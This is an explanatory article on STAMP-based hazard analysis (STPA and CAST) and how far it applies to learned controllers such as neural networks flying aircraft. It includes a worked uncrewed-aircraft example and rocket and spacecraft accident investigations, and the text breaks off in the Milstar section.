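# Systems-theoretic safety analysis of autonomous and AI-enabled control systems: what carries over from aviation and space

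## Safety as a control problem

Systems-theoretic safety analysis is a set of engineering methods for working out how a technical system could cause harm, or why it already has. Analysts examine everything that controls the system, including the software, the pilots, the managers who set budgets and the regulators who issue licences. They ask whether the commands these controllers give, and the information they get back, are enough to keep the system out of dangerous states. The methods rest on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, published it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Many of her cases come from aircraft and spacecraft. Some engineers have since applied the methods to controllers that are trained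 rather than explicitly programmed, such as neural networks that fly aircraft. Whether the methods work for these controllers is an open question.

### Accidents as chains of failures

In the older view, an accident is the end of a chain of events, each causing the next, that usually starts with a broken part or a human mistake. For example, moisture gets into a steel pressure tank and corrodes it, the weakened tank bursts at its ordinary working pressure, and the fragments hit someone. Engineers who hold this view try to prevent accidents by breaking the chain. They can coat the steel, thicken it, or lower the pressure as the tank ages. They can also add redundancy by installing two of a part where one would do. These measures raise reliability, which is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions.

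Fault tree analysis turns that picture into arithmetic. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page and works backwards, asking at each step which failures could have produced the event above. An "or" gate joins failures any one of which would be enough, and an "and" gate joins failures that must all happen together. With a probability for each part, the analyst can then compute one for the accident. Suppose a landing gear jams only when two pumps both fail, and each pump fails on one flight in a thousand. The "and" gate gives 0.001 × 0.001, or one flight in a million. (If either failure were enough, the figure would be about one in five hundred.)

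The multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent. Rising and Leveson (2018) argue in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* that failures in real vehicles are often related. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in a handbook for practitioners. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft did not move because the same malfunction had shut down the unit that powered them.

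Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from the parts up. The analyst lists the components, identifies each way they can fail, and traces the effects on the whole system. A common extension grades each failure by severity and likelihood; on one scale for spacecraft, "probable" means more than one chance in a hundred and "extremely remote" means at most one in a hundred thousand. Analysts can start early, with functions instead of finished parts, which Rising and Leveson count as an advantage over fault trees. Because analysts consider failures one at a time, the method handles combinations of failures poorly. Rising and Leveson advocate the rival theory, though, and a fault-tree practitioner would answer that a careful analyst adds shared causes, such as a common power supply, to the tree, which is a decent answer for hardware.

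### When nothing breaks

Software is harder, as an accident Leveson retells from a chemical reactor in England shows. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when the catalyst was already in the reactor and it had only just begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, leaving the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents were discharged into the atmosphere.

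The plant lacked a rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve, and nobody had told the programmers that the order mattered. Neither the computer nor the valves had broken, and a spare computer would not have helped because it would have run the same program.

Leveson thinks most software accidents are like this one. Software does not wear out. It causes harm when it carries out instructions that do not suit the situation, so analysts cannot give a meaningful probability to a fault-tree box that reads "software fails". Redundancy can even introduce problems. When NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer control system, every software problem found in flight testing came from the code that managed the redundancy, not from the simpler control software.

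The evidence for Leveson's general claim is weaker than her confidence in it suggests. The best numbers in *Engineering a Safer World* come from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, rather than from coding mistakes. However, the study covers only two spacecraft and only errors that testers caught on the ground.

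Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties. For example, if a commuter train's doors open whenever a passenger presses the button, even at full speed between stations, they may meet their specification every time and still kill someone. Doors that stick shut at every third station are unreliable, but nobody falls out of them. Safety also depends on the circumstances, since doors that stick shut can trap passengers during a fire.

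A critic could fairly say that the second train did fail as a whole, or that its engineers failed when they wrote the specification. Either way, an analyst who only lists parts that might break will not notice that a rule was never written.

### Constraints, process models and control structures

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to the whole system and arises from how its parts interact. An engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by testing it on a bench, but must know what plant it is used in to judge whether it is safe.

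Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. They separate the two because designers can properly control only hazards. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, cannot choose the wind direction, but they can try to stop radioactive material from getting out. A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they stay at least that far apart. In STAMP, accidents happen when the controls in place do not adequately enforce the constraints. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP also covers accidents that older models describe as chains of failures.

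Enforcement here means control in the engineering sense, in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback about the result. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the early systems theorist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process it controls, which STAMP calls the process model. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and target temperatures. A pilot's is a mental picture, and in ordinary software it may be a few variables that the program checks before issuing a command.

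Many accidents can be explained by a mismatch between a process model and the world. In her lecture slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson describes a 2012 landing in Moscow. A Tupolev Tu-204 touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The software's process model still showed the aircraft in the air, so it blocked the thrust reversers. Its designers had intended this behavior because reversers that deploy in flight are dangerous. The pilots knew they were on the ground and believed the reversers were deploying as usual. With little runway left, they commanded high engine power to stop faster. Without the reversers, that power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

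Controllers are themselves controlled. A pilot supervises the autopilot, an airline supervises the pilot, a regulator oversees the airline and a legislature oversees the regulator. A control structure is a diagram of these relations, with commands going down and feedback coming up, and drawing one makes the analyst look well beyond the machine. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) does this for the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, which happened while operators were restarting it after maintenance. The protective devices worked as designed, but one of them closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system and so trapped the gas that was building up. The automated control system had settings for normal running and gave the operators little help with a restart. The operators added heat because they thought the reactor was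 starting too slowly, and no display showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

Further up, the company had once tested the catalyst and found that it did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, and nobody repeated the test. Government inspectors, short of resources, mainly checked that the right procedures existed on paper, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

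The untested catalyst is an example of drift, which STAMP treats as normal. Leveson draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that people under pressure to save time and money adjust their work a little at a time, and that these adjustments push the whole organisation towards the edge of what is safe. Her main example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which stored methyl isocyanate, a chemical that reacts violently with water. The operating manual required refrigeration to keep it at or below 5 °C, with an alarm at 11 °C. The plant turned the refrigeration off to save money. The chemical then sat at nearly 20 °C, so the managers raised the alarm threshold to 20 °C, and the plant stopped logging the temperature. In December 1984 water got into a tank, and the gas that escaped killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates.

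The company and the Indian government blamed the worker who had been washing out a pipe. Leveson thinks that if the washing had gone well, some other mistake would have set off the same disaster. Nobody can prove this, but a similar leak the year before, with milder consequences, is some evidence for it.

According to a review of the 2011 book in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication about AI alignment research, the general concepts feel quite similar in the "conventional" and "new" techniques. This is partly true, since interlocks and spare parts are also controls in STAMP's broad sense, and good engineers asked about management long before 2004. A more serious worry is that the theory may be too broad. Leveson and Thomas write that it leaves out no causes, but if every possible accident counts as inadequate control, then showing that a particular accident fits is no evidence for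 the theory. The theory has to prove useful in practice, by leading analysts to dangers that they would have missed with a fault tree. Leveson concedes in the 2026 paper that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, the most common method in the process industry.

### Controllers that learn

The program at the English reactor followed rules that a person had written. A neural network is instead a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are measurements, such as an aircraft's speed and height, and its output is a command, such as an angle for the elevator. In between, layers of simple units multiply the numbers they receive by their weights, add the results, apply a simple formula and pass the answer on. The weights typically start as random numbers, so the commands are useless at first. A training algorithm then repeatedly makes small changes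 to the weights to bring the output closer to what the designers want.

The designers can express what they want through examples, such as recordings of a human pilot. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula gives the results a score, called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For landing, the formula adds points for a gentle touchdown on the runway and subtracts points for a crash. After a very large number of attempts, the network may land well without ever having been given instructions for landing.

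A controller is learned if its behaviour comes from training, and autonomous if it acts without a person approving each command. People often confuse the two. The software that shuts off a spacecraft's engines during a Mars landing has to be autonomous, because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, but it need not be learned, since engineers can write all of it by hand. A network that identifies runways in camera images and advises a human pilot is learned but not autonomous, while a network that flies the aircraft by itself is both. Leveson would still count the advisory network as part of the control loop, since the pilot acts on its output.

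Part of Leveson's argument applies directly to such a network. Weights do not wear out, and when a trained controller causes an accident, usually nothing has broken and it has computed exactly what its weights specify. Her remedy does not carry over as directly. For ordinary software, she wants system engineers to work out the safety constraints and give them to programmers, who write them into the code. A neural network has no line of code where "water before catalyst" could go, so its designers have to impose the constraint indirectly, through the reward or the examples, or build a separate mechanism around the network to enforce it.

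The process model is also harder to find in a trained network. In hand-written landing software, an engineer can identify the variable that records touchdown and ask what would make it wrong. A trained network may contain something equivalent, spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers, but an analyst would first have to establish that it exists.

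## How a systems-theoretic hazard analysis is carried out

STAMP is a theory of accidents and does not give analysts a procedure. In *STPA Introduction* (2020), John Thomas, who wrote the 2018 handbook with Leveson, presents two methods that provide one. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) before anything has gone wrong, ideally while designing the system, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) after an accident.

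STPA, as described in its handbook, has four steps. Analysts first define the losses, hazards and safety constraints, then draw the control structure. Next they look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and finally they work out why a controller would issue them. Bowers and Thomas give a small example in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, in which onboard software is landing an uncrewed aircraft under the supervision of a remote operator. The software can break off the landing and climb away, which is called a waveoff. In the example, it does this when too little fuel remains for another attempt.

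Their slides cover the middle of the analysis, from the unsafe command to its causes. The losses, hazards, constraints and most of the table entries below come from applying the handbook's rules to their example. (The slides go on to an aircraft that a neural network flies, but the software in the waveoff example follows an ordinary written rule.)

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The stakeholders begin by agreeing on the losses:

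- L-1: People die or suffer injury.
- L-2: The aircraft crashes or suffers damage.
- L-3: The aircraft damages something else.

The analysts then list the hazards, and note after each one the losses it can lead to:

- H-1: The aircraft is in the air without enough fuel to complete a landing [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-2: The aircraft touches down in a crosswind above its limit [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-3: The aircraft comes too close to a person, an obstacle or another aircraft [L-1, L-2, L-3].

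A hazard must be a state of the aircraft, so "strong crosswind" would not qualify. "Fuel gauge fails" would not qualify either because it is a cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook the less obvious ones. They also keep the word "unsafe" out of hazards, since "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" does not specify anything to check. As a rule of thumb, they suggest no more than seven to ten hazards.

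The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by stating the opposite condition. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires the aircraft to have enough fuel to complete a landing whenever it is in the air. A constraint can also state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, the operator must learn of the shortage in time to clear people from the landing area.

### The control structure

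The diagram for this aircraft needs only three boxes: the remote operator at the top, the on-board controller in the middle, and the physical aircraft at the bottom. The operator can request a landing or force one. The on-board controller steers the aircraft and can command a waveoff. It receives measurements of the aircraft's state, reports the fuel level to the operator, and confirms the landing. The operator also receives wind information from the ground.

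The arrows represent information, not wiring, so the analysts can leave out the radio link until later. An arrow also does not imply that a command will be carried out. The arrow for "force landing" means that the operator can send the command, and the analysts consider in later steps whether the aircraft then lands.

To decide what feedback each controller needs, the analysts start from its responsibilities. In the handbook's main example, a computer controls an aircraft's wheel brakes and is responsible for releasing and reapplying them in a skid. Its process model therefore has to include whether the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs the wheel speeds. The same reasoning exposes a gap in the uncrewed aircraft, whose on-board controller is responsible for not landing in too strong a crosswind but gets no feedback about the crosswind at the landing site.

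### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case environmental conditions. Analysts check each command in the diagram for four possibilities: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if the command has a duration, continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

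| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveoff (on-board controller) | No waveoff when the landing area is blocked [H-3] or the crosswind is above the limit [H-2] | Waveoff when fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] | Waveoff too late to climb clear of an obstacle [H-3] | Climb stops before the aircraft is clear of an obstacle [H-3] |
| Force landing (remote operator) | No forced landing when fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] | Forced landing when the landing area is blocked [H-3] | Forced landing after the fuel needed to reach the landing area has gone [H-1] | Does not apply to a single command |

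Bowers and Thomas supply two of these entries, the waveoff on low fuel and the operator's failure to force a landing.

Each entry has five parts in a fixed order: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The central entry reads "the on-board controller / provides / waveoff / when fuel is too low for another approach / [H-1]". The context must describe the actual state of the world. "Provides waveoff when its process model wrongly shows a strong crosswind" is a mistake because it gives a cause instead of a context, and causes should not be identified until the fourth step. "Provides waveoff, resulting in a crash" is also a mistake because it gives designers no condition under which to forbid the command.

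Analysts keep an entry in the table even if a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry for a waveoff on low fuel, for example, even though the operator can override it, because the override may not work and no designer would want the software to issue that command anyway.

Inverting an entry gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the on-board controller must not command a waveoff when fuel is too low for another approach. Engineers can sometimes fix the design at this point, as Diemert and Weber (2023) note in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. Usually, though, they need to know why the software would violate the constraint.

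### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action comes about, or how a correct command goes wrong on its way to the machine. The handbook lists four possible causes of an unsafe control action: the controller has failed physically, its decision rule is wrong, another controller has sent it a bad command, or its process model does not match reality. The process model may be inaccurate because feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misreads feedback it received correctly. For example, the wheel speeds on a braking aircraft can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, and a brake computer could conclude that the aircraft has stopped.

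A correct command can also fail to be carried out as intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical interlock to hold the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open. Several hours later he released the interlock, and the door carried out the pending command and killed him.

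Bowers and Thomas build two scenarios for the waveoff, one for each controller.

*Scenario 1, the on-board controller.* The aircraft has too little fuel for another approach, and the wind at the landing site is within limits. High on the approach, the aircraft has a lot of sideslip (sideways motion through the air). The software has no measurement of the wind on the ground, and its designers assumed that sideslip at a certain altitude is about the same as the crosswind at the landing site. Its process model therefore contains a crosswind too strong for landing. The software follows its rule for that case and waves off immediately, without waiting for a measurement lower down, and the aircraft climbs away on the last of its fuel [H-1].

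*Scenario 2* concerns the remote operator, who can see that fuel is low. A report from the ground gives an acceptable crosswind, and the software has confirmed the landing without taking crosswind into account. The aircraft's feedback includes no crosswind figure because somebody considered it redundant. The operator reasonably expects the aircraft to land and does not force it to. The waveoff then comes without warning. The operator will naturally request another landing, which the software will break off for the same reason. By the time the operator thinks of the override, there may not be enough fuel left to use it [H-1].

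Nothing has broken in either scenario. The software's command follows from its process model and the operator's inaction follows from a different one, and the two models differ on the wind. An engineer who reviewed the software alone might pass it, since waving off in a strong crosswind is good practice. Someone who reviewed the operating procedure might pass it too.

The handbook requires complete scenarios like these. It describes the most common mistake as listing single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "feedback delayed", which hides how several small factors combine. For example, "sideslip is an imperfect measure of crosswind" would look minor on such a list.

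### From scenarios to requirements and tests

Analysts can turn each flaw in a scenario into a requirement and use each requirement to devise a test. At an early stage, they should specify what has to be true but not how to achieve it, so that designers can still choose between, say, a wind sensor at the landing site and a radioed report.

| Flaw | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sideslip at altitude stands in for crosswind at the landing site | The on-board controller must not infer the crosswind at the landing site from sideslip at altitude alone | Simulate approaches with high sideslip at altitude and light wind below, and check that no waveoff follows |
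| The waveoff rule ignores fuel | The on-board controller must compare the remaining fuel with the fuel for another approach before it waves off for crosswind | Repeat the approach with fuel just above and just below the threshold |
| The operator gets no crosswind figure and no warning | The on-board controller must show the operator the crosswind value it is using, and give a set number of seconds' warning before a waveoff | Feed in a high value and time the warning |
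| The procedure does not cover a repeated waveoff | The procedure must tell the operator when to force a landing instead of requesting one again | Put operators in a simulator, give them an unexpected waveoff on low fuel, and measure how long they take to override it |

Analysts record the links between these items. The first requirement traces back to Scenario 1, then to the waveoff on low fuel, then H-1, and finally the losses. If someone later proposes a different wind sensor, engineers can look up which hazards the change affects.

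A test programme can also create hazards, for instance when pilots deliberately apply extreme commands to see whether an aircraft recovers. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) therefore includes the test organisation in the control structure, between design and everyday use. Montes, a US Air Force officer, applied STPA to planning an actual product test, compared the results with those of the Air Force's usual safety planning, and surveyed professional testers on the method's usefulness.

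### Contexts as combinations

So far the analyst has had to think of the dangerous contexts unaided. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives a way to generate them. He writes an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is the type, CA is the command and C is the context. T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided", and he puts timing in extra columns.

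The context C is a combination of conditions. Each condition pairs a variable with one of its values, such as "fuel = too low", and no variable may appear twice. The variables come from the hazards. H-1 involves fuel, H-2 involves crosswind and H-3 involves obstacles, so a controller that must avoid all three hazards needs all three variables in its process model. A combination of S, T, CA and C is unsafe only if it causes at least one of the listed hazards.

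For the waveoff, three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts:

| Fuel for another approach | Crosswind | Landing area | Hazard if waveoff given | Hazard if waveoff not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Within limit | Clear | None | None |
| Enough | Within limit | Blocked | None | H-3 |
| Enough | Above limit | Clear | None | H-2 |
| Enough | Above limit | Blocked | None | H-2, H-3 |
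| Too low | Within limit | Clear | H-1 | None |
| Too low | Within limit | Blocked | H-1 | H-3 |
| Too low | Above limit | Clear | H-1 | H-2 |
| Too low | Above limit | Blocked | H-1 | H-2, H-3 |

In Scenario 1 the aircraft is in the fifth row, where a waveoff is clearly wrong, but the software's process model puts it in the seventh. The last three rows show that the earlier constraint, "must not wave off when fuel is too low", is incomplete, because with low fuel and a blocked landing area both choices lead to a hazard. Someone has to decide which hazard is worse, or redesign the operation so that the aircraft diverts before it reaches that state. Thomas found the same kind of conflict with train doors when there is a fire on a moving train. He suggested letting passengers escape into the neighbouring carriages, a solution the door controller could not provide.

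His table for the command to open the doors also has three two-valued variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is lined up with a platform. He merged the eight combinations into five rows, since the platform makes no difference while the train is moving or during an emergency. Before merging, each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of contexts, so a single command with ten such variables has 1,024. Splitting the crosswind into four bands would also double the waveoff table.

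Thomas (2013), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2012 report, calls the procedure "brute-force" and admits that it takes a long time when there are many variables. He proposes algorithms to do part of the work. A computer can list the combinations, but engineers still have to judge which are hazardous because there is usually no detailed model of the system's behavior early in a project. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* gives other reasons for a formal version, including consistency checks and requirements precise enough for a computer to execute. It lists the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese uncrewed cargo spacecraft, among the applications.

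### Several controllers and human controllers

The operator and the on-board software can both decide whether the aircraft lands, and in many systems more than two controllers share authority. Thomas analysed a nuclear plant's main steam line valve, which four controllers can order to close: a human operator, an ordinary control system, an automatic protection system, and a backup for the protection system. Their commands all go to a priority module, which passes one to the valve according to a fixed ranking. Thomas notes that, in that sense, the module can send commands too.

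No single way of dividing authority is always safest. If several people can each stop an operation, they can do so quickly, but each may assume that another will. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but slows everyone down. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airline pilots and their company's operations centre, which share certain decisions equally under US rules, and where confusion about who was deciding has led to accidents.

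For shared control, analysts add to each controller's process model who is in charge at the moment and what the other controllers are doing. They look for commands that conflict, and for commands that nobody gives because everybody expects someone else to. On the uncrewed aircraft, the design would have to settle whether "force landing" overrides "waveoff" when both arrive together, and the operator would need some way to tell which command took effect.

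A human controller goes through the same four steps, but the list of possible causes is longer. The handbook divides a person's mental model into models of the surroundings, the automation, the machine and the other controllers. Scenario 2 is a fault in the model of the automation, since the operator is right about the wind and the fuel. People update these models from displays, training, what they see and hear, and the feel of the controls. They also tend to assume that their commands have been carried out. Software can make the same error, but engineers can check the code for it.

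Researchers have added more guidance on this part of the method. Montes refines the process model for human controllers and adds human-engineering and organisational factors. Diemert and Weber cite work by Stringfellow and France that also extends STPA to human and organisational factors. The handbook advises bringing in a human factors specialist and describes its list of human causes as far from exhaustive.

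### Working back from an accident

CAST uses the same control structure and process models to explain a loss that has happened. Leveson's 2011 book sets out the steps, which investigators need not complete strictly in order:

1. Name the hazard that led to the loss and the safety constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure as it stood at the time.
3. Establish the events just before the loss.
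4. Examine the physical equipment: what failed, what interacted badly, and which protections did not work.
5. Move up the control structure one level at a time. At each level, find out how and why the controllers there allowed the inadequate control below them.
6. Look across the whole structure for failures of communication and coordination, and for changes that weakened it over the years.
7. Write recommendations.

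For the Tu-204 at Moscow, the hazard would be that the aircraft did not slow down enough after touchdown. In the fourth step, investigators would find that switches did not trip and the thrust reversers stayed shut. An older-style inquiry might stop there, or at the pilots' command for high engine power. In the fifth step, investigators would ask why applying power seemed right to the pilots, what the cockpit showed them about the reversers, what they had been taught about the software's logic, and how that logic was approved without anyone allowing for a soft landing in a crosswind.

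CAST investigators ask similar questions to STPA analysts, but about an accident that has happened rather than imagined scenarios, some of which will never occur. Because they know the outcome, it is easy for them to see any earlier decision as a blunder. To counter this, Leveson recommends assuming that most people were trying to do a good job and looking for what made their actions seem sensible to them.

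### No probability and no proof

STPA does not produce a probability. The waveoff analysis shows how the aircraft could run out of fuel but does not estimate how often this would happen. Leveson and Thomas think nobody could make such an estimate before there is a detailed design, or even afterwards for a system that depends heavily on software. Past records are little help with a new kind of system. Leveson and Thomas also report that teams on real projects have often dismissed plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely.

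STPA cannot show that an aircraft meets the numerical targets aviation engineers commonly work to, such as losing all wheel braking on fewer than five flights in ten million. Analysts can rank STPA findings by the severity of the losses they are linked to, but not by likelihood. Engineers disagree about whether omitting probabilities is a defect or the honest choice.

There is also no proof that the analysis has found everything. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". They do not set out the proof, but the claim is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in content, timing or duration. (The handbook puts a wrong amount or direction under "given".) But this guarantees only that there is no fifth type. The unsafe control actions listed under each type depend on the analysts, and Leveson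 and Thomas write that their guidance for finding scenarios is "almost surely incomplete". In the handbook's worked example, the list of reasons why a brake computer might miss a touchdown is left open with an "Etc."

The context tables look rigorous but have the same weakness. They cover every combination of the variables they include, but those variables come from a list of hazards that people wrote. A team that forgot about crosswind would fill in four rows instead of eight, all of them correctly, and might never ask where the software gets its wind figure.

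## Accident investigations: rockets and spacecraft

The team that forgot about crosswind was hypothetical, but official investigations of lost rockets and spacecraft describe real teams that left out something just as important. Leveson and her colleagues often cite these accidents in support of STAMP. Several of the best-known inquiries finished before STAMP appeared in 2004, so their investigators were not trying to confirm it and did not use CAST. Sorting their findings into constraints, commands and process models is therefore a later interpretation.

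### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, swerved off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could explain the loss with unusual certainty because searchers found both of the rocket's inertial reference units near the launch pad, investigators read out the units' memories, and a simulation using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

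An inertial reference unit measures a rocket's movement and orientation. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. The active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the standby unit.

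The design of Ariane 5's inertial reference system came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its software included an alignment function that works out, before launch, which way is down and which way is north. The function assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could halt a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

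One of the function's internal values, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below the limit while the function was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The loss then took less than three seconds:

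1. At 36.7 seconds the value in the standby unit passed the limit. The conversion produced an error, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same.
3. In place of measurements, the active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer read it as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
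5. At 39 seconds the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the first error.

In STAMP's terms, the violated constraint was that the rocket must not turn so far across the airflow that the air tears it apart. The unsafe control action was full nozzle deflection while the rocket was on course. The main computer's process model contained the wrong attitude because the software treated a fault report as a measurement. Both units were still working when they switched themselves off.

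The second unit, like a spare computer at the English reactor, gave no protection because it ran the same program on almost the same numbers. The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off the bad unit and use the good one. It thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

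Engineers had examined this conversion years earlier. They looked for every operation that could cause such an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity, and because they reasoned that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values in range. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. Partners at several levels of contract agreed to the decision. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units, so the supplier never tested them against it, though it tested them rigorously for their physical environment.

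The project team had another chance to catch the error in its simulations of complete flights. The team originally planned to connect the real units to the simulator. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units should already have passed their own tests and partly because the simulator could not feed them precise enough signals. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision carried a definite risk, because such a test is meant to check the whole system in its particular use.

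The case fits STAMP well, but finding the error did not require it. An ordinary range check using the right trajectory would have exposed the error, as would a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable. An STPA team might have asked what the units' software assumed about the flight, or it might have written "both units send wrong data" without investigating why.

### Mars Polar Lander

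NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, when it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000), the probable cause was that the software shut down the descent engines while the lander was still in the air.

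Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and engineers knew that the movement could briefly set off the sensors. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It was not supposed to use the sensors until the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres. It waited until then to act, but it never erased the earlier record.

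At 40 metres the software also checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were signalling contact. By then the legs had stopped shaking and the sensors were correctly signalling no contact, so they passed. Because a touchdown was already on record and the sensors had passed, the software cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second. JPL describes two leg-deployment tests on a similar lander in a chamber that imitated Martian conditions. In both, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cause the shutdown. Adding one line of code to reset the record corrected the software for the next lander.

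The engines had to keep running until the lander was on the ground. The software treated the lander as having landed while it was still descending, the reverse of the Tu-204 accident at Moscow, where the software treated an aircraft on the ground as still in the air. The system requirements included a rule against using the sensors too early, intended to protect against false signals, but did not mention those signals. Engineers left the rule out of the software specification, so nobody tested for it. They did include a requirement to start reading the sensors early, which was meant to prevent the sudden jumps in processor workload that had caused trouble on previous missions, and this precaution contributed to the new error. The journalist Graham Warwick, covering NASA's findings on the loss, adds that one test missed the false signals because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and that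 engineers did not repeat it with the wiring corrected.

JPL connects these slips to the project's budget, since it had to land on Mars for about half of what the previous lander had cost. About ten people at JPL oversaw the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Many of the contractor's developers worked 60 hours a week, and some worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person working on them, with no colleague to check the work.

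This accident complicates the case against older methods, because a fault tree analysis identified the danger before the landing. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a false touchdown signal. They asked how the software guarded against this, and Lockheed Martin's description of the design and testing satisfied them. The safeguard did not work, but an STPA team that relied on the same description could also have accepted it. The review board recommended doing more fault tree analysis, and doing it earlier.

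The cause is also less certain than Ariane's. To save money, the project had decided that the lander would send no data during its descent. The board found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling, but it listed six other plausible causes and had no flight data to rule them out.

### Milstar, Starliner and Hakuto-R

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a US military communications satellite, Milstar, in a useless orbit. Aviation Week, in *Murphy's Law*, called it the most expensive launch accident in Cape Canaveral's history and attributed it to a misplaced decimal point. Someone preparing the software for the Centaur upper stage had typed a constant in the roll rate filter as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. With the wrong value, the control software received a roll rate of almost zero however fast the stage was rolling. The stage became unstable and, as Rising and Leveson recount,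 used up the propellant for its small steering thrusters.

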